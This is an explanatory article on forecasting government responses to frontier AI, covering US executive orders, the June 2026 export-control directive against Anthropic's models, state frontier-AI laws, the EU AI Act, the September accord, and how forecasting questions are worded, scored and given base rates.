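# Forecasting how governments will respond to more capable frontier AI

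## Frontier AI policy and what governments had done by December 2026

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, orders and agreements that governments use to try to influence how companies build and release the most capable AI models. Forecasting it means estimating which measures governments will adopt, and when. The methods come from political forecasting, where people have long made numerical predictions about elections, wars and the passage of bills. The forecasts are for people who already have to guess at future policy, such as a developer planning a launch or a state legislator deciding whether to wait for Washington.

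A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside its developer's control, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Governments have reason to care about the difference because a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers but cannot withdraw one that people have already downloaded.

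A *probability forecast* gives the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a described event will happen by a deadline. A *base rate* is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Forecasters usually start with the base rate, then adjust for the case at hand. A *superforecaster* is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

### The instruments

News reports use the word "regulation" for government actions that differ in who can take them, how quickly, and whether companies must comply. A forecaster who doesn't distinguish between these actions can make a wrong forecast even after judging the politics correctly.

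Congress had passed no statute on the release of frontier models by early December 2026, though Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals. In the United States, both chambers of Congress normally have to pass a statute and the president has to sign it. A statute binds companies directly and lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president that binds federal agencies. It reaches private companies only where a statute already gives the president power over them. A successor can cancel it with a signature, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

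Agencies can also make rules that bind companies, under powers that Congress has given them, but they usually have to publish a draft and take comments first. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights, the trained parameters. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department rescinded the rule in May 2025. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, instead describes a policy of not enforcing it. A forecast that the rule would be "repealed" could be judged right or wrong depending on which description is used.

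An export-control directive is much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. This notice, known as an "is informed" letter, requires no public draft or comment period. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to a House committee in July 2026 that the best-known such letter on AI had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

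State laws bind companies that do business in the state. Congress can override these laws, which is called preemption. A president cannot override them by executive order but can direct federal lawyers to challenge them in court. The last kind of policy is the voluntary accord, a set of commitments that companies sign with a government, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

### The record

| Date | Act | Instrument | Whom it binds |
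|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, 99 to 1 | Vote on an amendment | Nobody; states keep their powers |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State law | Frontier developers, since January 2026 |
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Executive order | Federal agencies |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State law | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 |
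| 2 June 2026 | Order on voluntary pre-release review | Executive order | Federal agencies; developers may take part |
| 12 June 2026 | Licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export-control directive | Anthropic, until 30 June 2026 |
| July 2026 | Illinois' SB 315 | State law | Large frontier developers, from the start of 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Start date in the EU AI Act for enforcement against general-purpose models | EU statute | Companies offering such models in the EU |
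| 29 September 2026 | "Super intelligence" order | Executive order | Federal agencies |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary accord | Nobody, in law |
| 3 December 2026 | First deadlines under the accord | Voluntary accord | Nobody, in law |

### State and European law

The first two federal acts in the table concerned state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate tied its own version of the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The vote imposed no new obligations and left states free to keep legislating.

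Trump returned to the subject of state AI laws in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous and to attach conditions to some broadband funding. The order binds only federal agencies, so the state laws stayed in force. The practical result was that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

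Three states passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for and handles severe risks. California requires frontier developers to publish one, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers. Illinois went further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law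 firm Morrison Foerster, calls a first for a state.

The European Union has had a statute, the AI Act, since 2024. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most powerful models have heavier duties: they must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September pointed out that the White House's framework for testing models has no comparable public reporting standard.

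These European duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no comparable statute for restricting a model's release.

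Discussion of delaying the AI Act is mostly about rules other than those for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not propose to move the August 2026 date for enforcement against general-purpose models, so a forecast about a delay needs to specify which chapter of the Act it covers.

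### The June order and the Anthropic directive

The second Trump administration mostly left frontier developers alone for more than a year after taking office. The executive order of 2 June 2026 was a clear change of course, and *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it that way the same day. Trump had backed away from an earlier version shortly before. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order gives the government 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

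Under the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before showing the model to other outside partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Every step is optional for the developer, and Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

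Ten days later the government used compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The letter was prompted by a report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

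The directive formally applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

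The directive ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list of entities (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, which had lasted 18 days, and both models came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These are the company's own promises and are about as binding as the later accord.

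Lutnick's authority to issue the letter is doubtful. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad licence requirement on those grounds.

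The Harvard Law Review essay raises a more basic problem, which is whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The rule therefore applies only if technology is released, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The bureau wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access alone does not count as release, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had taken the view that using software remotely, over the cloud, is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

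Commerce could reply that access to a model might amount to a slow handover of the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code, with much labour, from the compiled program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs. The essay's argument seems stronger, though it rests on regulations that predate frontier models. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which leaves unsettled whether the department may impose such controls again.

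### Whether Washington approves releases

Commentators' descriptions of the resulting system contradict one another. In early June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the government had no veto over a launch. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies got access to the newest models, but it also included a White House official's denial that the administration approves private companies' releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system.

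The June order neither gave the government power to block a release nor removed any it already had, though people have read more into it. Before the May draft, some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* goes slightly too far in saying that the final wording explicitly forbids that approach. Section 3(c) states only that *this section* does not authorise a licensing scheme, and section 5 leaves intact whatever authority agencies hold under other laws, including export control.

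The public record contains one case of officials using compulsion and one of officials using persuasion. The compulsory case, the Anthropic directive, ended in what the people involved called approval, but this was approval to bring back models that the government itself had restricted. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Anthropic used the same word for the decision of 26 June.

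The other case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes its announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government and regarded the arrangement as a "short-term step". The announcement came on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off under the directive. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what a letter from Lutnick could do to a competitor, and this probably played some part in its decision.

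It is harder to establish what happened after June because the White House has not published the rules. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, and had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October. The threshold for coverage is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

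Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cites sources who say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether participating developers have in practice agreed to wait for approval.

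The US government has no general power to approve frontier releases. It has claimed, on weak legal ground, the power to require a licence for a named model, and has used that power once. It also makes requests that companies have reasons to agree to. Forecasters therefore have only one case from which to estimate the base rate of binding federal release restrictions on frontier models. Whether the GPT-5.6 request counts as a second depends on how the forecasting question defines a restriction.

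### The September order and accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* reports that the order applies to federal agencies' communications, websites, reports and policy documents and leaves existing laws unchanged. The order does not directly change anything for companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That definition may matter more than the new name, because it could later determine which models a rule covers.

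The same day he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI; Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Under the accord a frontier developer should:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
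- have an internal team check that those controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- put an independent committee of the board over the whole arrangement

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

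The accord first gained deadlines on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a first compliance review by its board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

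## How a policy question is worded, resolved and scored

To forecast whether the accord's six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a forecaster needs to know whether a signed contract counts or the auditor must have started work, whether five of the six companies are enough, and who decides if critics say that one of the auditors isn't independent. Two forecasters who make different assumptions about these points can give very different probabilities even if they expect the same events.

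*Resolution criteria* are rules, written in advance, for deciding whether the event in a question happened. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, the people who run the question use them to *resolve* the question as Yes or No.

### From a vague question to a scorable one

"Will the government regulate AI?" has no usable answer. Going by the events of 2026, a reasonable person could defend either Yes or No. Six decisions turn it into something that can be scored:

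| Decision | The question so far |
|---|---|
| Start | Will the government regulate AI? |
| Actor | Will the US federal government regulate AI? |
| Instrument | Will Congress and the president enact a statute on AI? |
| Binding force | Will they enact a statute that places legal duties on AI developers? |
| Threshold | Will they enact a statute that makes developers get federal approval before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations? |
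| Deadline | Will the president sign such a statute, or Congress override a veto, before 1 January 2028? |
| Source | Will the text on congress.gov show that this has happened? |

Small differences in who must act can change the answer. In June 2025 the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), about a budget bill with a moratorium on state AI rules. Senate passage was enough for a Yes. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities, asked about the same bill in *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), but a Yes there required a moratorium of at least five years and the president's signature. If the Senate had passed a three-year moratorium, Good Judgment Open would have recorded a Yes and Metaculus a No.

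The kinds of legal instrument a question accepts matter most in a year when the president is more active than Congress. Some questions exclude executive orders. Others, such as Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, accept them if they impose a safety requirement on private companies. The order of 2 June 2026 would not qualify even under that rule, because developers can decline the review.

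*Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) shows how a threshold affects what counts. The question, from the think tank RAND's crowd-forecasting project, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, covered controls on frontier AI taking effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. It was open when Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, but a letter to one company, however drastic its effects, doesn't meet the requirement that controls "apply broadly and not be limited to a single country or entity".

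A question with a deadline needs to specify which legal step counts, because laws are passed, take effect and are enforced at different times. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. "Will New York regulate frontier developers by the end of 2026?" therefore resolves Yes if the signature counts and No if the effective date does. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* avoided one such ambiguity by closing once the governor signed or vetoed the bill, regardless of any later override of a veto.

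The choice of resolution sources matters in this field because governments can act without leaving a public record. For its export-control question, RAND accepted Commerce Department announcements, the Federal Register, updates to the export regulations and executive orders. But the department could also restrict a model through an "is informed" letter. These letters are confidential, so the restriction would not appear in any of those sources unless the department or the company disclosed it.

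Making a question more precise can narrow it until nobody cares about the answer. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection compiled for the funder Open Philanthropy, calls the line between questions fit for a tournament and questions too hard to resolve "fairly arbitrary". It suggests that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus, which asks for explicit and rigorous wording, than Manifold, which is less strict.

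### Two questions about federal legislation before 2026

In January 2025, the combined forecast of 25 people on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* before 1 January 2026 was 65 percent, with a range from 49 to 90. Later that year, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave 1 percent to a question with the same deadline, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI or lets agencies do so. The word "substantively" probably accounts for little of the difference.

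RAND's criteria were long. Both chambers had to pass a bill, and the president had to sign it or Congress override the veto. The bill also had to:

- name AI, machine learning or something similar in its text
- create binding requirements, such as mandatory standards, prohibited uses or compliance rules with enforcement behind them
- target AI specifically, beyond general regulation of technology

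Executive orders, agency rules under existing law and non-binding guidelines did not count. Neither did general privacy or cybersecurity laws, research funding, study committees or measures that only defined AI. RAND's staff would decide anything else by the "spirit" of the criteria, so forecasters were partly predicting the staff's judgment.

The Metaculus title required only that a federal bill on AI regulation "pass". That wording by itself is much looser, because it sets no minimum for how much the bill must regulate, and a bill can pass Congress without becoming law.

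The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) tested both wordings when it became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid notice, as Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains. Many specialists treated the Act as AI law. Zweifel-Keegan and Bushey called it a federal "privacy, AI law" in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, shows it as the only one enacted.

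There was a reasonable case that the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* met RAND's listed criteria, taken alone. The Senate's text names both machine learning and artificial intelligence in its definition of a digital forgery, and it imposes binding duties. The Act was weakest on the requirement to target AI specifically, because its ban also covers real photographs. RAND had addressed this in the background text above the criteria, which classed the bill as a rule about publishing AI-generated content and not about AI systems or their development. The Act did not count, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved the question as No.

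The Act did not produce a Yes on Metaculus either. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) was still open at the start of November, more than five months after the signing, and forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 1 percent. Steptoe's January 2026 tracker lists no other enacted law that could have qualified, so this question almost certainly also resolved as No.

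That leaves the gap of 64 points. Setting the two crowds' forecasts side by side by date shows how little of it lay between the crowds:

| Date in 2025 | Metaculus | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| January | 65% | no figure |
| 1 May | no figure | about 4% |
| 13 August | no figure | 1% |
| By 9 September | 5% | no figure |
| Start of November | 1% | no figure |
| December | no figure | 1% |

The May figure comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which lists the crowd's forecast as 1 percent in December, down three points from 1 May. The two crowds were about four points apart in late summer and no longer differed by November. Meanwhile, the Metaculus forecast had dropped by 64 points while the question's title stayed the same.

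Part of that drop reflects the shorter time left for a bill to pass. If the chance of passage had been the same every month, a 65 percent forecast for the whole year would have fallen to about 28 percent by 9 September and 16 percent by the start of November. The actual forecasts were far lower, so the forecasters must also have learned something. The obvious candidate is the debate in Congress that spring and summer over whether to stop states from regulating AI. The number of forecasters also grew from 25 to 126, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical.

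Wording may still have had some effect. Some of the January forecasters may have expected a law like the TAKE IT DOWN Act to qualify, then cut their estimates when it didn't. Late in the year, both forecasts were so close to zero that a difference in wording could hardly show. The comparison supports an effect of about four points in late summer, but there is no RAND figure for January. This evidence doesn't justify quoting the original 64 points as the effect of a stricter definition.

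Large changes in a forecast are fairly common even when the question's wording stays the same. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, the crowd put the chance of new US export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights during 2025 at about 55 percent on 9 May. The forecast was down to 10 percent by mid-December, and the last one recorded was 5 percent. The question resolved as No.

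### The June 2026 near miss

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and other forecasters, collected predictions of when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Froman called this a "de facto ban" in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

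The letter did not count. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the organisers' account of the survey, explains that a directive had to restrict a system's release, and these models were already out. Fable 5 had launched three days before the letter, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes, so the organisers applied their rule correctly to that model. Mythos 5 is less clear-cut because only a few partners had it, which is hardly a public release.

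If the letter had arrived on 8 June, the day before the launch, it would have met the question's timing condition. Someone would still have had to decide whether a letter about foreign nationals, based on export law, counts as restricting a public release on safety grounds. It probably does, since a gap in the model's safeguards prompted it. But because it might not have counted, a forecaster who gave such a letter a 30 percent chance should have given a "yes" resolution a somewhat lower one.

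OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is hard to classify. This time the government stepped in before the general release, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as limiting the launch under pressure. But OpenAI was agreeing to a government request, so the episode is a No if "restrict" requires a legal order and a Yes if successful pressure is enough. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it would watch the news about GPT-5.6 to see whether government actions met the criteria.

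The rule about initial release excludes much of what governments are likely to do. Officials often learn about a flaw only after the public has the model, when any action is too late to count. Some of the European Commission's powers under the AI Act are excluded too, because a request to withdraw or recall a model applies to one already on the market. LEAP's probabilities therefore cover only part of the risk to a company planning a launch. For example, an 18-day shutdown starting in the first week of sales would hurt the company badly but would not count toward resolving the question.

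### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecast of 50 percent always gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every number, so scores from different sites may not be comparable.)

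The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

The best possible score is zero and all others are negative. Metaculus uses a rescaled version, its baseline score, which for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome). A forecast of 50 percent earns 0 points, and a correct forecast made with certainty earns 100. In Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), forecasters gave a 30 percent probability to an event that did not happen. They had therefore given 70 percent to the actual outcome, which works out to 48.5 points.

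A forecast of 1 percent, like RAND's on federal legislation, scores as follows:

| Score for a 1% forecast | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Logarithmic (higher is better) | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| Metaculus baseline (higher is better) | 98.6 | −564 |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she really believes. The logarithmic penalty rises more steeply as a mistaken forecast becomes more confident. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81, compared with a slightly worse 0.98 for one who said 1 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty doubles from 2.30 to 4.61, and it is infinite for a forecast of zero.

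This matters for AI policy, where many questions concern unlikely events. If one forecaster always says 1 percent and another always says 5 percent, the first scores slightly better each time the event doesn't happen. A single Yes cancels the advantage from 39 Nos under the logarithmic rule and from 32 under the Brier rule.

The date of the forecast also affects the score. RAND's crowd would have earned a Brier score of about 0.30 for its May forecast on export controls and 0.0025 for its final one. The score improved because little time was left by December for a rule to appear, not because the crowd's judgment had become a hundred times better. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare the January forecast on Metaculus, which scores 0.42 if the question resolved as No, with RAND's final 1 percent. A fair comparison would use forecasts that both crowds made on the same day.

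### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 10 percent of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10 percent will happen. To check calibration, one groups a large number of resolved forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group resolved Yes. A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. Someone who gives each of 100 bills a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated if ten pass, but those forecasts don't distinguish the bills that pass from the ones that fail.

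No single question can show whether a forecast of 1 percent was right. RAND's two resolved questions, with final forecasts of 1 and 5 percent, both resolved No. If the questions were independent, the chance of two Nos was 94 percent under RAND's forecasts and 64 percent under a forecast of 20 percent for each. The outcome was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under RAND's forecasts as under the much higher ones.

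Ten Nos in a row would also be weak evidence about the underlying probability. Such a run has a 90 percent chance of occurring if each event has a 1 percent probability, and a 60 percent chance if each has a 5 percent probability. Even a true rate of 25 percent would produce it about one time in 18. Rejecting a rate of 1 percent or more at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take about 300 consecutive Nos.

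Nobody has 300 independent questions on frontier AI policy. The existing questions depend heavily on one another because the same president and Congress decide most of them. Ten questions about federal AI statutes in 2025 could all have resolved as No because of one deadlock, and would then have carried little more information than one question. Platforms can get more results by asking short-term questions. In August 2025, for example, Metaculus asked where its own forecast on mandatory safety checks would stand 11 days later. But those results measure how well people predict other forecasters, which is a different skill from predicting Congress.

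## Base rates and statistical models of whether a measure passes

Forecasters don't have hundreds of independent questions about frontier AI policy, but they do have records of what happened to the hundreds of thousands of bills that members of Congress have introduced since 1947. They can start from the share that became law and adjust it for the bill at hand. The hard part is deciding which past cases resemble the present one.

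### How many bills become law

In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), members introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law). Of these, 274 became law, or 1.7 percent. The counts of introductions come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024 for the first year, 2026 for the second). The summary table for the first year wrongly gives 63 new laws. The list printed after it has 34, as does the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

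Most bills die in committee. Each bill normally goes to one or more specialised committees, which can "report" it to the full chamber or ignore it. Committees reported 1,378 (8.5 percent) of the 16,202 ordinary bills to the chamber where they were introduced. The share used to be higher. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, found that 13.2 percent of the 51,762 House bills from 1993 to 2011 got out of committee. Nearly 90 percent of the bills that committees sent to floor debate then passed the floor vote.

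Urgent bills can skip the committee stage. The bill that raised the federal debt ceiling in 2023 became law five days after it was introduced, and no committee reported it.

The share of bills that became law fell from 8.4 percent in 1947–48 to 7.4 percent in 1987–88 and 2.4 percent in 2021–22, calculated from the counts in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). But Congress now passes fewer, longer laws, many of which contain what would once have been separate bills. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages to 24 over the same 75 years, and the total number of pages nearly quadrupled. So the chance that a given idea becomes law has probably fallen more slowly than the chance that a given bill does.

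Federal bills about AI become law about as often as federal bills overall. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) scanned 82,967 federal bills from 2015 onwards and found 558 with AI in the title, of which 14 became law. That is a rate of 2.5 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for all bills and joint resolutions between 2015 and January 2025. Some of the 558 may still have been pending, so the final rate could be slightly higher. None of the 14 restricts the release of frontier models.

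State legislatures pass a far larger share of their bills than Congress does, over 30 percent across all subjects according to Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle's *Predicting Legislative Floor Action*. The share is lower for AI bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144, or 12 percent, became law, down from 16 percent in 2024. The number of AI bills had nearly doubled in a year, and a fashionable subject probably attracts many bills whose sponsors don't expect them to pass.

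Even for a single year, the base rate varies by source. For 2024, MultiState counts 99 state AI laws out of 634 proposals, or 16 percent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 131 laws, and *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* puts the number of proposals in the Stanford data at 629, which gives a rate of 21 percent. Since the proposal totals are almost the same, the difference probably comes from which laws each source classifies as AI laws.

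### Choosing the reference class

A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. These are some candidates for a forecast about an AI bill:

| Reference class | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All federal bills and joint resolutions, 2023–24 | 274 of 16,554 | 1.7% |
| Federal bills with AI in the title, since 2015 | 14 of 558 | 2.5% |
| House bills reported by a House committee, 2023–24 | at most 178 of 831 | at most 21% |
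| State AI bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 144 of 1,208 | 12% |
| State AI bills, 2024 (MultiState) | 99 of 634 | 16% |
| State AI bills, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 131 of 629 | 21% |
| Colorado bills mainly about AI, 2021 to early 2026 | 13 of 38 | 34% |

The Colorado figures come from CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation. Nine of the 38 bills were from 2026 and may still have been pending, so the share that eventually pass could be as high as 45 percent. The figure for reported House bills is an upper bound because it counts all 178 House bills that became law in that Congress, including some, like the debt-ceiling bill, that bypassed the committees.

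A forecaster who uses the rate for all federal bills on a Colorado bill will be wrong by a factor of about 20. A less obvious mistake is to overlook that every row gives the chance for *one particular bill*, while many forecasting questions are about whether *any* bill of a certain kind will pass. If three independent federal bills each have a 2.5 percent chance, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975³, or 7.3 percent. Only 12 percent of state AI bills passed in 2025, yet the answer to "Will any state pass an AI law next year?" is almost certainly yes. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had passed one by the middle of the year.

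Narrowing the class to bills very like the one in question leaves fewer cases, and a pattern in those cases may not last. Yano and colleagues ran into this problem with committees. The House Appropriations Committee approved about half of its bills, while the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee approved only 7 percent. Yet adding a bill's committee to their model made its predictions worse, and they suspect that the pattern didn't carry over from one Congress to the next.

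All of these classes contain only bills. Even a perfect model of Congress would not have predicted the federal government's actions on frontier models in 2026, which were executive orders, an export-control letter and a voluntary accord.

### From a rate to a probability

The share of bills that pass is no help with a question such as whether the government will restrict another frontier model within a year. Outsiders can't count the restrictions that officials considered and dropped, so there is no denominator. What they can count is events per year. A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant, the probability of at least one event within a given time is:

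P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The formula comes from cutting the period into n short steps. The chance of an event in each step is about rate × time / n, so the chance of no event in any step is (1 − rate × time / n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−rate × time), so P, the chance of at least one event, is 1 − exp(−rate × time).

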